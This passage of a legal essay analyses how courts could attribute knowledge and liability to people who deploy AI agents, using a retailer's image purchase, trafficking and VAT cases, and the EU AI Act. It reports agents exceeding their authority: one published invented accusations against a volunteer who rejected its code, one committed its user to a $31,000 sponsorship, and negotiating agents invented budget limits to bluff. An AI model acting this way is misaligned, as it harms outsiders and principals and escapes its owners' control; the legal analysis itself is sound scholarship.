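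Suppose the cook keeps making pancakes and says each time that they were supposed to be a cake. One batch could be an accident, though the cook would have to prove it. After many batches made the same way, we would conclude that the cook wants to make pancakes. Similarly, Bant thinks courts should look at how a company's system actually operates, including the steps it leaves out, its default settings and whether the company changes anything when harm occurs. A company can be taken to know the features its system needs to work, and if it claims a mistake, it should have to show one.

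The High Court of Australia considered a case of this kind in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A private college enrolled students whose fees the government paid directly to the college, leaving the students with a debt for the fees plus 20 percent. Some recruiters signed up people who were unsuitable or didn't realize what they were agreeing to. To guard against this, the college had phoned new students to check on them and withdrawn those who hadn't started studying by the date when the debt arose. In September 2015 it removed both controls, knowing the risks they were there to reduce. The court held that running the enrollment system this way was unconscionable conduct, which is a civil wrong under Australian consumer law.

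Two of the seven judges, Michelle Gordon and James Edelman, gave separate reasons that cited Bant's work. Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems", and Edelman wrote that a court could find a company's intention in its systems without attributing any individual's state of mind to it. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporting the reasoning that Gordon adopted, but Bant says only that this is arguable.

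So the University of Melbourne's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* goes too far when it reports that the High Court found companies to think and act directly through their systems, as if the whole court had adopted the model. The court's own summary, *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), doesn't mention the idea. It also describes a much more traditional step in the same case, which made the college's parent company liable because the knowledge and conduct of one man, its chief operating officer, counted as its own.

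Lower courts have begun to use the model. In April 2026 a judge in Victoria approved it as a way to prove a public body's state of mind, according to the University of Western Australia's record of *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation* (2026). The model isn't yet generally accepted. Australia's companies and financial services regulator, defending itself against claims about its own knowledge and purpose, argued that a body corporate's state of mind must be tied to identifiable people, according to Sprintlaw's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Palmer* (2026). Cheong thinks English judges have been moving toward similar reasoning, without saying so, in cases about the duties of parent companies to people harmed by their subsidiaries.

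Edelman described systems that a company built with the authority of its senior people, while Gordon accepted that a system may develop by itself as a practice. The difference matters for AI agents because an agent may settle into a habit that nobody approved, such as skipping a slow check when a deadline is close. Such a habit would count against the company more easily on Gordon's approach, at least once it had lasted a while.

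Bant's model covers automated tools, and she argues that their settings reveal what the company chose. But she assumes that code "has no autonomy in decision-making". That's reasonable for ordinary software, because somebody wrote down each step and the company can fairly be taken to know the important ones. An AI agent works out many of its steps as it goes, so the company may know the goal it set and the limits it imposed without knowing the method. The less the company specified, the less a court can infer from the system about what the company knew.

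### A warning in three pieces

A harder version of the image purchase involves three sub-agents. One reads complaints that a studio called Oldname photographs people without their consent. Another checks business records and notes that the seller, Newname, used to be called Oldname. The third pays Newname for the 500 images. None of them has done anything a reasonable person would object to, given the information it had, and imputing each one's knowledge to the principal separately does not help the people in the pictures.

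American courts that add up a company's knowledge have added up what its people knew. If software doesn't count as an agent, the retailer's total is what its human staff knew, which is nothing. A court would have to extend the doctrine to software before any version that counts knowledge could help. The table assumes that a court has done so.

| Version | What the retailer knows when it pays | What could change the answer |
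| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding up facts only | Three unconnected facts about Oldname, Newname and a payment | Very little |
| Adding up facts and drawing conclusions | That people accuse its seller of taking pictures without consent | A limit on which conclusions count |
| Flagrant indifference | Nothing about this seller | A law requiring the retailer to check sellers |
| Diamantis's functional test | Probably the connection between the two names, if it was cheap to find | The cost of searching all the notes, and what similar retailers do |
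| Bant's systems intentionality | That its system pays sellers without looking at what other sub-agents found | Evidence that the omission was a real mistake |

The case for adding up knowledge is stronger here than it was for the bank. Employees inevitably have separate minds, but the division between sub-agents is a design choice. The same software could have given the whole job to one agent, which would have read about Oldname, seen the change of name and then paid. It would be strange if the retailer knew about the problem in that case but not when it, or its software supplier, had split the job three ways. There may be good reasons to split the job, since a model handles a long job badly when its working text gets too full, but people divide up office work for the same reason.

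Combining the notes is also easier than combining what human employees know, because nobody has to hold a meeting or remember anything. The software could search all the notes for the seller's names before each payment. Under Diamantis's test, how easy this is counts heavily against the retailer. Industry practice may count in its favor, because there isn't yet much settled practice for purchasing agents. A retailer that bought early, before anyone knew which checks were normal, would have the better defense. This is a little uncomfortable, because an entire industry could stay ignorant by agreeing, or just happening, not to look.

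Under Bant's approach, the accusation is instead that the retailer ran a buying system with no step for stopping a payment when something looked wrong. This doesn't require proof that the retailer knew anything about Newname. After one purchase, the retailer could plausibly say that it had expected the sub-agents to share their findings. If people complained about the pictures and it kept using the same arrangement, that excuse would eventually stop being plausible, as the cook's did. The approach is therefore most useful against retailers with a record of such purchases. It helps the victims of the first purchase less, particularly if their claim depends on what the retailer knew about specific pictures.

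Even under the harshest version of this view, the retailer would know only about accusations, so the effect on damages would be much the same as under imputation. Accusations would be a weak basis for a criminal conviction, and the D.C. Circuit's reasoning suggests that the view might also fail in a civil case under a statute that punishes.

### One operator, one agent

The collective knowledge doctrine barely helps Scott Shambaugh. The operator of the agent that attacked him was, by their own account, a private person running an experiment, with no colleagues whose knowledge could be added to their own. Setting up a company to run the agent wouldn't have changed this if the operator was its only employee.

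The agent itself had all the information, since it researched Shambaugh, wrote the article and published it. The difficulty is attributing that information to the operator, and pooling knowledge doesn't help with that. The operator did switch among models from several providers, each of which could be said to have held part of the information, but those companies didn't work for the operator as tellers work for a bank, and the doctrine has never pooled the knowledge of unrelated businesses.

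Bant's method looks more promising, because the operator had a system, and a court could infer from its standing instructions that the operator meant the agent to publish without review. The court couldn't infer that the operator meant to publish falsehoods about a particular volunteer, though leaving the same setup running after the agent reported an angry reaction would count against the operator. Courts have long drawn such inferences about individuals, so a theory designed for companies adds little.

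The extended mind is the only one of these theories that began with a single person, but the operator is a poor match for Otto. Otto looks things up in his notebook all the time and trusts what he finds there. The operator had planned to read the blog, but nothing in their account shows that they relied on it in that way, and they may never have consulted it.

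## The view that deployers have a duty to check

Imputation and collective knowledge both apply only if a person or a program has noticed a problem. Under either doctrine, a retailer that told its agents to look only at the price would therefore be legally safer than one whose agents researched the seller.

Some people avoid this result by starting from what the deployer should have done. They think whoever sets an agent to work must take reasonable steps to learn what it publishes and buys, and that the law should treat a deployer who doesn't as knowing what those steps would have shown. This is the "should have known" standard of US negligence cases.

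A victim must show that some step was reasonable and that it would have revealed the problem. Suppose the retailer should have asked the seller for the models' signed consent forms. If the seller had no forms, the retailer counts as knowing that there were none. If the seller would have sent 500 convincing forgeries, the retailer doesn't count as knowing that consent was missing, even though it was careless not to ask.

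### What a hotel should have noticed

American trafficking law already works this way for civil claims. Since 2008, victims have been able to sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture they "knew or should have known" was engaged in trafficking. Congress set a stricter standard for the crime of benefiting from sex trafficking, which generally requires knowledge or reckless disregard.

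Many of the defendants are hotels. In *M.A. v. Wyndham Hotels & Resorts* (2019), a woman sued several hotel companies over hotels where a trafficker had sold her. According to her complaint, traffickers paid in cash and asked for rooms near the exits, she refused housekeeping on their instructions, and the trash cans held an extraordinary number of used condoms. She also alleged that the companies knew trafficking was common in hotels and hadn't trained their staff to recognize it. The judge let the case go ahead because the companies could be liable without actual knowledge. In July 2025 a federal jury in Georgia awarded $40 million to a woman whom traffickers had sold at a motel near Atlanta when she was 16.

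Judges disagree about how specific the signs must be. In *S.J. v. Choice Hotels* (2020), a federal judge in New York rejected a claim against a hotel franchisor because a general awareness that trafficking sometimes happened at its franchisees' hotels was not enough. The Seventh Circuit required less in *G.G. v. Salesforce.com* (2023). Salesforce had sold software and business advice to Backpage, a classified advertising site where a trafficker had advertised a girl. The court allowed the girl's suit to proceed and did not require her to show that Salesforce should have known about her in particular.

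### A buyer linked to someone else's tax fraud

The European Union has a similar rule for buyers, which comes from *Kittel* (2006), a decision of the EU's Court of Justice about value added tax. A business pays this tax on what it buys and claims it back from the government. In a common fraud, a trader imports phones without paying the tax, sells them for €100,000 plus €20,000 in tax, and disappears with the €20,000. The buyer, who may be honest, then claims back €20,000 that the government never received.

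The Court held that the tax authority must refuse the claim if the buyer knew or should have known that the purchase was connected with fraud, even if the buyer did not profit from the fraud. Buyers who take "every precaution which could reasonably be required of them" keep their right to claim.

Later cases made clear that buyers don't have to investigate every supplier. In *Mahagében* (2012), the Court said that tax authorities can't generally require buyers to verify that their suppliers had the goods and paid their taxes. But if there are signs of fraud, a reasonable trader may have to inquire about the supplier before buying. In *Mobilx* (2010), the English Court of Appeal held that buyers should have known of the fraud only if there was no other reasonable explanation for the circumstances of the purchase.

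So in both areas the duty to inquire usually begins with a red flag. The hotel needn't investigate every guest who pays cash, and the phone dealer needn't audit every supplier.

This is hard to apply to AI agents, because the hotel clerk and the phone dealer were there to see the signs and an agent's deployer usually isn't. If the duty began only when a human saw a red flag, a deployer could avoid it by never looking, and the view would in effect be the same as the narrow one. Defenders therefore need a standing duty to make sure that red flags reach somebody, as well as a duty to investigate them when they do. The closest parallel in the trafficking cases is the complaint that hotels hadn't trained their staff.

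### Choosing and supervising an agent

Several scholars have proposed duties of this kind for AI. Kolt starts from a rule in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* that makes principals liable for harm resulting from their own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". A nightclub that hires a doorman with a record of beating customers is liable under this rule because it was careless in hiring him. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

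This rule is attractive because it rests on the principal's own fault. It therefore makes no difference whether software can know anything or is an agent in law, two questions that cause much trouble for imputation. The duty also starts when the deployer chooses the agent, before any red flag has appeared.

Kolt would divide liability among the many companies behind an agent according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to compensate for it. The answers depend on facts such as who had seen the safety test results and who could change the agent's design. In the image purchase, the retailer could have told the agent to stop when it found complaints, and the developer could have made the sub-agents share their notes.

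The Restatement's rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt isn't sure that this limit suits agents whose behavior is hard to predict. Removing the limit would make the rule much less like negligence, however, because deployers would be liable for failing to prevent harm that no reasonable person would have anticipated.

### Asking before acting

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, puts most of the duty on developers. Under his "Reasonable Agent" standard, an agent needs four features:

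1. It describes any high-risk action and gets the user's approval before taking it. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects outsiders, involves significant money or has legal consequences.
2. It shows its sources and how uncertain it is when it gives advice.
3. It regularly checks that it is still pursuing what the user asked for.
4. It keeps a log that is hard to alter.

The developer has to meet most of this duty when designing the product. A case that *The New York Times* reported in March 2026 shows why Yao wants the approval step. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay for the sponsorship, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000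 to attend. Yao thinks that a general request for access to an event shouldn't authorize a commitment of that size, and that the developer, or whoever set up the agent's powers, may be liable for letting it make one.

Yao compares a user like Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor, specifying the result and leaving the method to the contractor. People who hire contractors usually aren't liable for their contractors' wrongs. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that under this sort of rule, operators could escape liability by not controlling their programs. Yao answers that a user who knowingly gives an agent blanket authority shares the blame, and that even an informed user can't authorize a developer's product to publish invented accusations. This answer works for a well-designed commercial product with clear settings, but less well when the user assembled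 the agent from free software and wrote its instructions, because then the user made most of the choices that Yao expects a developer to make.

The log is the main evidence under this standard, and courts would use it to find the step at which the agent left its task. If the log is missing or incomplete, Yao would let the court presume the facts least favorable to the company that controlled the logging. So a deployer could not improve its position by switching the log off, though it might under a rule that depends on the log's contents.

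Yao admits that nobody has tested the standard against court decisions or how people actually use agents, and that users may get into the habit of approving everything.

### Warnings that the system produced

If a drug company's own trial data predict a side effect, the company can't call it unforeseeable. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI, proposing that courts treat an AI system's design and records as evidence about the people responsible for it. The system's goals are evidence of what those people intended, its predictions are evidence of what they could foresee, and its safety features are evidence of how careful they were.

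They again focus mainly on developers. A developer would be deemed to know about risks identified in its system's logs and would have to act on them. This duty would grow as systems get better at predicting trouble. Users' responsibility would depend on what they knew or could have known about the system. Someone who gives an ordinary instruction to a system with weak safeguards is mostly blameless, but someone who exploits a system's known weaknesses may be negligent or willfully blind.

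Chicago deployed ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunshots and alerts the police, and a man spent nearly a year in jail after an arrest based on one of its alerts. In 2021 the city's inspector general found that only 9.1 percent of police responses to the alerts had produced documented evidence of a gun crime. The vendor disputes the finding, but Mukherjee and Chang think it helps show that the city should have known how unreliable the alerts were. They seem right, because the city could have learned this without investigating anything itself.

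Their proposal includes a safe harbor, under which nobody is at fault if an AI system causes harm that a reasonable developer couldn't have predicted, that the system's own warnings didn't flag, and that weak safeguards didn't make possible. Developers could also defend themselves with evidence of good safeguards, such as compliance with recognized standards.

It is unclear how much protection the safe harbor would offer in practice. Mukherjee and Chang also suggest charging developers with knowledge of risks reflected in a model's training data. For a large language model, that data includes much of the public internet, which has something on almost every risk. Unless courts limited this part of the proposal, the safe harbor would cover very little.

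### Other people's incidents

The proposals so far look at what a deployer or developer could learn from its own system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) argues that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions and doing irreversible damage are now enough to place such harm within what a deployer "knows or ought to know". It cites the negligence statute of New South Wales, under which a risk is foreseeable if the person knew or ought to have known about it.

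Supporters of the duty argue that it applies even though nobody can predict what a particular agent will do, because courts ask whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground can foresee that a child may get hurt without knowing which child will pick it up. Deployers should likewise expect agents to be unpredictable. Blycha and colleagues conclude that no responsible director could approve the use of an agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority. On this view, every organization that uses agents has this duty before launch.

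They also say the duty covers agents the company never approved. According to the paper, employees in most organizations now use AI agents without permission, so directors ought to know this is happening and take steps to find out about it.

How much this argument proves depends on how broadly we describe the kind of harm. It is foreseeable that agents sometimes do damage, and that is enough to require some precautions, but not to show that the retailer should have known that this seller's pictures were unlawful. Yao makes the related point that foreseeability at this level helps to show that somebody had a duty, but not how to divide the fault. The general news obliges a deployer to check, and the deployer should count as knowing only what the check would have found. On this reading, the argument is compatible with *Tiffany v. eBay*, where eBay's general awareness of fakes didn't amount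 to knowledge of any one listing.

Blycha and colleagues use the argument to support a much bigger proposal, in which an independent registry would link every AI agent to a legally responsible person and software would check the agent's legal authority before each act. One can accept their point about foreseeability without agreeing that the registry and the checks are the right precaution.

### What governments require so far

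Few of these ideas are binding law. The strongest official duties on deployers are in Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" AI systems. Deployers must:

- use the system according to its instructions and have competent people oversee it;
- monitor how it operates, and if they have reason to think that it poses a risk, suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities;
- keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period, which must be at least six months.

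These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include hiring, credit scoring and policing. The rules for AI in certain regulated products start in 2028.

Buying stock photographs and writing a blog are not on the list. The act also doesn't treat people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. So even after the start date, Article 26 will probably cover neither the retailer nor the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. The act does have a newer rule that directly concerns content. Since December 2, 2026, it has prohibited the use of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, as *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from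 Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains.

Article 26 isn't a rule about deemed knowledge either, and the penalty for breaking it is a fine. But the monitoring and logging it requires would give victims evidence, and a court might well consult the article when deciding what a careful deployer does.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI's harmful output. For someone using a system privately, the presumption would have applied only if they had interfered with how it worked, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

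Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination by AI systems in areas such as jobs and housing. This was probably the closest any American state came to a general duty to check. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that drops the duty of care. From January 1, 2027, businesses that use automated systems for decisions in these areas will mainly have to notify people, explain unfavorable decisions and keep records.

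Singapore has the most detailed official advice on AI agents specifically. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, recommends limiting the tools and data an agent can use, requiring human approval at important points, testing agents before release and monitoring them afterward. The framework is voluntary, but a court in any country could use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

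### Turning the duty into steps

A general duty to be careful isn't much help to someone about to start an agent. The steps below are a reasonable reading of what the proposals and official rules have in common. They divide the work among private users, companies and the developers whose products they use.

| Step | Private user | Company | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vetting before launch | Try the agent on something harmless. | Test it on realistic jobs, including some with dishonest sellers. | Test widely and publish the known failures. |
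| Spending and publishing limits | Keep a low spending cap and approve posts about other people. | Set caps for each task and decide who can approve exceptions. | Make safe limits the default. |
| Checks on sellers | Buy from established shops. | Ask new sellers for proof of their rights, and ask again after a warning. | Make sure the part of the agent that pays can see what the other parts found. |
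| Sampled review | Look through what the agent has posted. | Have someone read a random selection of the logs and every serious warning. | Produce logs that people can read and can't easily alter. |
| Complaints channel | Put a working contact address on anything the agent publishes. | Give complaints to someone who has the power to stop the agent. | Provide a way to report an agent whose owner is unknown. |
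| Response after notice | Look within a day or two and take down anything clearly wrong. | Pause the activity the same day and set a deadline for a decision. | Provide an off switch that works. |

The private user's column is short because most private use is harmless to outsiders. If your agent buys you the wrong shoes, you bear the harm. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, distinguishes people who choose to rely on AI, like the driver of an autonomous car, from people who have no say, like a patient whose hospital uses AI without telling him. Shambaugh and the people in the retailer's pictures are in the second group. A private user whose agent can reach strangers should therefore do some of the things in the company's column, however small the operation.

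Companies can afford more checking than private users can, and their agents do more. A company can also have someone other than the person who wants the purchase review the warnings, which a private user can't do.

Some steps make sense only for the developer. A shopper or retailer cannot, for example, rewrite the software so that the paying sub-agent sees the vetting sub-agent's notes. Some developers already build in approvals. Yao notes that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex can ask permission before running commands or using the network. He says these controls address technical dangers but leave a gap at legally important moments, such as making a large payment or publishing a claim about someone.

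The response time is the easiest step to state as a rule. US websites that host users' posts must already remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. A person with one agent and one blog could meet a similar deadline without much trouble. A company that has to judge whether 500 pictures are lawful might need longer, but it could stop using them in the meantime.

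### When a $250 check is worth making

The best-known answer to how much checking is enough comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that whether the owner should have kept someone aboard depended on the burden of the precaution (*B*), the probability of an accident (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*.

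Suppose that someone at the retailer could confirm that the seller has a signed consent form for each of the 500 pictures. At thirty seconds per picture and $60 an hour, the check would cost $250. Suppose also that if some of the pictures are unlawful, the people in them will suffer $150,000 of harm in total.

If there is a 2 percent chance of this happening, the expected harm is 0.02 × $150,000 = $3,000. That is twelve times the cost of the check, so the retailer has a duty to check. If the chance is 0.01 percent, the expected harm is $15, and the retailer has no such duty. The expected harm equals the cost of the check when the chance is about one in 600.

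Strictly, we should compare the cost with the harm the check would *prevent*, since no check catches everything. But in the 2 percent case, the check would be worth making even if it caught only one problem in ten.

The sub-agent's note moves the retailer from one case to the other. Before anybody knew about the complaints, this looked like an ordinary purchase from an ordinary seller, and a 0.01 percent chance may have been a fair estimate. A credible report that the seller takes pictures without consent could easily raise it to 2 percent or more. A red flag raises *P*, which explains why *Kittel* and the hotel cases put so much weight on red flags.

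The standing duty to pass warnings on is usually much easier to justify than the full check. A software rule that holds a payment whenever another sub-agent has raised a concern about the seller might cost a few cents per purchase, so even an expected harm of $15 justifies it.

If 10,000 customers each face $15 of expected harm, none of them has a duty to run a check that costs $250, but their total expected harm is $150,000. By the same arithmetic, a developer that could remove most of this risk by spending $50,000 on one feature ought to build it.

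In this test, *L* is the harm to everyone, not the bill that the retailer expects to pay. If only one victim in twenty ever sues, a retailer that counts only its own losses will calculate an expected cost of $150 instead of $3,000, and will skip a check that it owes. The numbers are also guesses. Nobody has good statistics on how often image sellers lack consent forms. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that an AI system's own risk estimates could supply *P* and *L*, which would be useful if those estimates are reliable. A rough estimate will often do, because the retailer only needs to know whether *P* is clearly above or below one in 600.

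### Is the duty too vague?

The strongest practical objection to this view is that deployers cannot tell in advance whether they have checked enough. Businesses made the same objection to the "reason to know" standard in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and persuaded Congress to drop it. A small firm told to take "reasonable steps" may either spend far too much on lawyers or stop trying to comply and hope nothing goes wrong.

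Uncertainty of this kind is normal in negligence law, and people still drive cars and run restaurants. It usually shrinks over time. *Kittel* was very open-ended when the Court decided it, but later judgments narrowed it, and the British tax authority has published examples of the questions it expects traders to ask, such as whether a deal leaves them with no commercial risk. Herbosch argues that tort law can handle AI agents with targeted changes rather than an overhaul, and the same is probably true here. Yao's standard is also easier to apply than most, because a court can check whether a product had an approval step or a log without evaluating the agent's decisions.

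A list of features may lead companies to tick the boxes and stop thinking. Courts have generally refused to treat common practice as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather forecasts. Most tugs had no radios either, but Judge Learned Hand found the owner liable and wrote that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting new devices. This is a good answer to the worry that retailers could all stay ignorant because none of them checked sellers.

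The vagueness objection is much stronger in criminal cases. People shouldn't go to prison because a jury decides, with hindsight, that they should have spent another $250. Sensible defenders of the duty limit it to compensation, as Congress mostly did in the trafficking statute. Defenders also need to explain where the duty comes from. If a statute requires someone to have acted "knowingly" and doesn't mention what they should have known, judges who read in a duty to check do what the D.C. Circuit refused to do in the SAIC case. A legislature can avoid that objection by writing "knew or should have known."

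### Checking and delegating

People use AI agents so that they don't have to do the work themselves. If they must review everything an agent does, they might as well not have one. Kolt argues more generally that relying too heavily on human oversight is impractical and undermines the purpose of using agents, which work faster and on a larger scale than people can follow.

This is a good argument against a duty to watch every step, but none of the proposals imposes that duty. In the image purchase, a human buyer might need forty hours to choose 500 pictures, which at $60 an hour is $2,400. If the agent costs $50 and the check costs $250, the retailer still saves $2,100. Employers don't watch their employees all day either, but they set budgets and read complaints.

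The Hand test is enough to protect delegation of cheap, routine tasks, because deployers don't owe a check that costs more than the harm it prevents. An office that lets an agent reorder printer paper, for example, doesn't have to check the orders.

For some tasks, though, the only adequate precaution is for a person to look at each result, and publishing accusations against named individuals may be one of them. The duty then defeats much of the purpose of delegating, and I think its defenders should accept this. If someone can't run an agent that accuses people of misconduct without reading the accusations, it's fair to conclude that the task isn't ready for delegation.

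Deployers could also use other AI systems to check their agents. Kolt thinks this is promising but points out that the monitors may fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. What the duty can achieve depends heavily on how well these checks work.

### What the operator and the retailer should have found out

The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh is hard to defend on this view, because they skipped some very easy precautions. They could have added one line to the setup telling the agent to show them any post about a named person before publishing it. They could also have read the posts, which would have taken a few minutes a day.

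It is less certain that the attack was foreseeable. In February 2026 there were few published examples of an agent retaliating against someone who had rejected its work, and the operator could argue that nobody had thought of that risk. But an unsupervised blogger told not to back down could obviously end up insulting someone, and courts ask only whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. The next operator will have a much weaker argument, because Shambaugh's case has now been published.

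If the operator had read the draft, they would have seen at once that the agent was attacking a volunteer who had just closed its request. They couldn't have told from the draft alone which details were invented, but they could have compared it with the public discussion on GitHub. If the operator had a duty to screen what they published, and free speech law allows such a duty, a court could reasonably find that they should have known that at least some of the claims had no support.

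After publication, it is easier to treat the operator as having known about the article, because the agent's report of negative feedback was a red flag. On this view, the operator counts as knowing about it within a day or so, whether or not they opened the blog, since they could have done so in minutes.

Yao's analysis of the same incident allows that a developer may be to blame if it let an agent publish without a review step. OpenClaw's developers made it easy to run an agent with few limits. But the operator chose the agent's instructions, models and schedule and gave it a blog, so the operator bears most of the responsibility.

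Once a sub-agent had noted the complaints, the retailer should have had some way of bringing them to a person before payment, and that person should have asked the seller about consent. If the seller would have admitted that it had no consent forms for forty of the pictures, the retailer counts as knowing about those forty. This goes further than imputation, which charged the retailer only with knowing that people had complained. If the seller would have lied convincingly, the duty to check adds nothing to imputation.

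A duty to check would help victims most under a law that makes a company liable if it "should have known". It would affect damages less. The retailer would no longer qualify for reduced copyright damages, as under imputation, but carelessness alone isn't willful infringement, and it would be hard to call a careless use "knowing" under New York's advertising law.

If there had been no complaints for the sub-agents to find, the retailer probably would have had no duty to make the $250 check. On this view, it would then have done nothing wrong, even if forty of the pictures were unlawful. The people in them could recover only under laws that don't depend on what the retailer knew or should have known.

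## The view that the principal answers whatever it knew

Some lawyers think the retailer should pay the people in its pictures even if it made every check worth making. The retailer sent the agent out to buy and kept the pictures, so on this view it should bear the loss, whatever anyone at the retailer knew or could have found out.

### Choice, benefit and proof

The retailer chose to use an agent because it was much cheaper than a human buyer. If the agent puts a small risk on people who never agreed to it, some of the saving is a cost that the retailer has moved onto them.

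A duty to check leaves part of that cost with the strangers. If ten thousand customers each reasonably skip the $250 check, the victims still lose about $150,000, or $15 per customer. Under strict liability the customers pay that $150,000, and anyone for whom the agent isn't worth an extra $15 stops using it for that job. A negligence rule makes people take more care, but it gives them no reason to do less of a risky activity they already do carefully.

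The victim has very little evidence of what the agent knew. A photographer who sees his picture on a billboard doesn't know which sub-agent read what, or whether the retailer kept a log. Under strict liability he only has to prove that the picture is his and that the retailer used it.

In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas interviewed one of the few open defenders of this position, Anat Lior, a law professor who also advises an insurer. Lior compares AI to a tiger, whose owner pays if it escapes and bites someone, however good the cage was. She admits that her position is currently unpopular, and she expects the law to move to negligence once people have discovered "the seat belts and the airbags of AI".

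The comparison to a tiger is of limited help. Under the traditional American rule, the owner of a wild animal always pays for the harm it does, but the owner of a dog pays without fault only if the owner knew that this particular dog was dangerous. (Many states have since passed stricter laws on dog bites.) An agent that reorders printer paper seems more like a dog, so whether its principal pays without fault would again depend on what the principal knew.

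### What employers already pay for

The more common model for this view is an employer's liability for its employees' wrongs, which lawyers call *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the delivery company pays, even if it chose and trained the driver well and did not know he was driving badly. Under this rule the employee commits a complete wrong and the employer owes the damages, whereas imputation treats a principal as knowing a fact that its agent knew.

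An employer is liable only for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of the job. Under the Restatement, that means work the employer assigned or conduct under the employer's control, but not an "independent course of conduct" that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. If a driver borrows the van to go to a party, the employer isn't liable for his driving. The UK Supreme Court applied a similar limit in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020). An internal auditor had put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues on the internet. He had the data because of his job, but the supermarket wasn't liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against it.

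In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan describes a user who asks an AI agent to buy supplies for a party. Along the way, the agent gets into an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds him. Making the user pay would stretch the employer's rule a long way, since the fraud had nothing to do with the party. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, stress the opposite kind of case, where a principal who gives an agent a broad mandate, such as "negotiate the best available terms", takes on the risk of whatever the agent does in service of it.

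These positions are compatible, but the test behind them fits software badly because it depends on whose purposes the employee meant to serve. The auditor had a grudge and a life outside work, but an AI agent normally has only the job its user gave it. A court would probably have to ask whether the act was a step toward doing that job, even a foolish one, and most misbehavior by agents would then fall within the scope.

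For now, all of this is analogy. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, points out that under existing law only human beings and legal entities can be employees, and sees no sign that courts or legislatures are inclined to change that.

### When the wrong itself requires knowledge

Employer liability makes an employer answer for a wrong that somebody has already committed. If a driver wasn't careless, there is no carelessness for his employer to answer for, and if a salesman honestly believed what he told the buyer, his employer hasn't committed fraud through him. So a rule that the principal answers for everything its agent does is enough to settle some claims, but not others, such as fraud.

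| Claim | What the victim must prove about someone's state of mind | Is it enough that the agent's act counts as the principal's? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying a protected photograph | Nothing | Yes |
| Using someone's picture in advertising, New York | Nothing for compensation, knowing use for exemplary damages | For compensation only |
| Careless misstatement | That someone failed to take reasonable care | No |
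| Fraud | That someone knew the statement was false, or didn't care | No |
| Receiving stolen goods | That someone knew they were stolen | No |

An experiment by Gervais and Nay shows how the fraud row could matter. They had AI agents negotiate contracts with each other in 100 sessions. Without being told to bluff, the agents invented budget ceilings and cost limits that weren't in their original objectives. If a human negotiator's invented ceiling amounted to fraud, the employer would answer for it, because the negotiator knew it was invented. When an AI agent makes the same false statement, it's unclear whose knowledge would make it fraud.

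If we say that the agent itself knew, liability depends on which piece of software had the information. Ramakrishnan describes a user who tells one of a company's chatbots something that shows she is suicidal. A week later she asks a different chatbot from the same company about tall buildings near her, and it answers. If the company is liable only for chatbots that behaved carelessly, it may owe nothing, since the second one had no warning. Ramakrishnan thinks it makes no moral difference which chatbot she spoke to, and that courts should ask whether the company ought to have connected the two conversations, which is again a duty to check.

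Petrin thinks real gaps in liability are rare, because someone can usually trace the harm to a failure in design, testing or supervision. He allows for two. In the first, everybody took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable. In the second, the offense requires knowledge or intent that no human behind the AI had. Strict liability closes the first gap, but it closes the second only if the legislature removes the knowledge requirement or the courts replace it with something else.

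### Whose statement is it?

Courts have already had to decide whether a company can deny responsibility for what its software tells customers. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned Jake Moffatt, who asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days after buying a ticket. According to another page of the same website, they could not apply after the trip. Moffatt bought two last-minute tickets and applied within days, but the airline refused.

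Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

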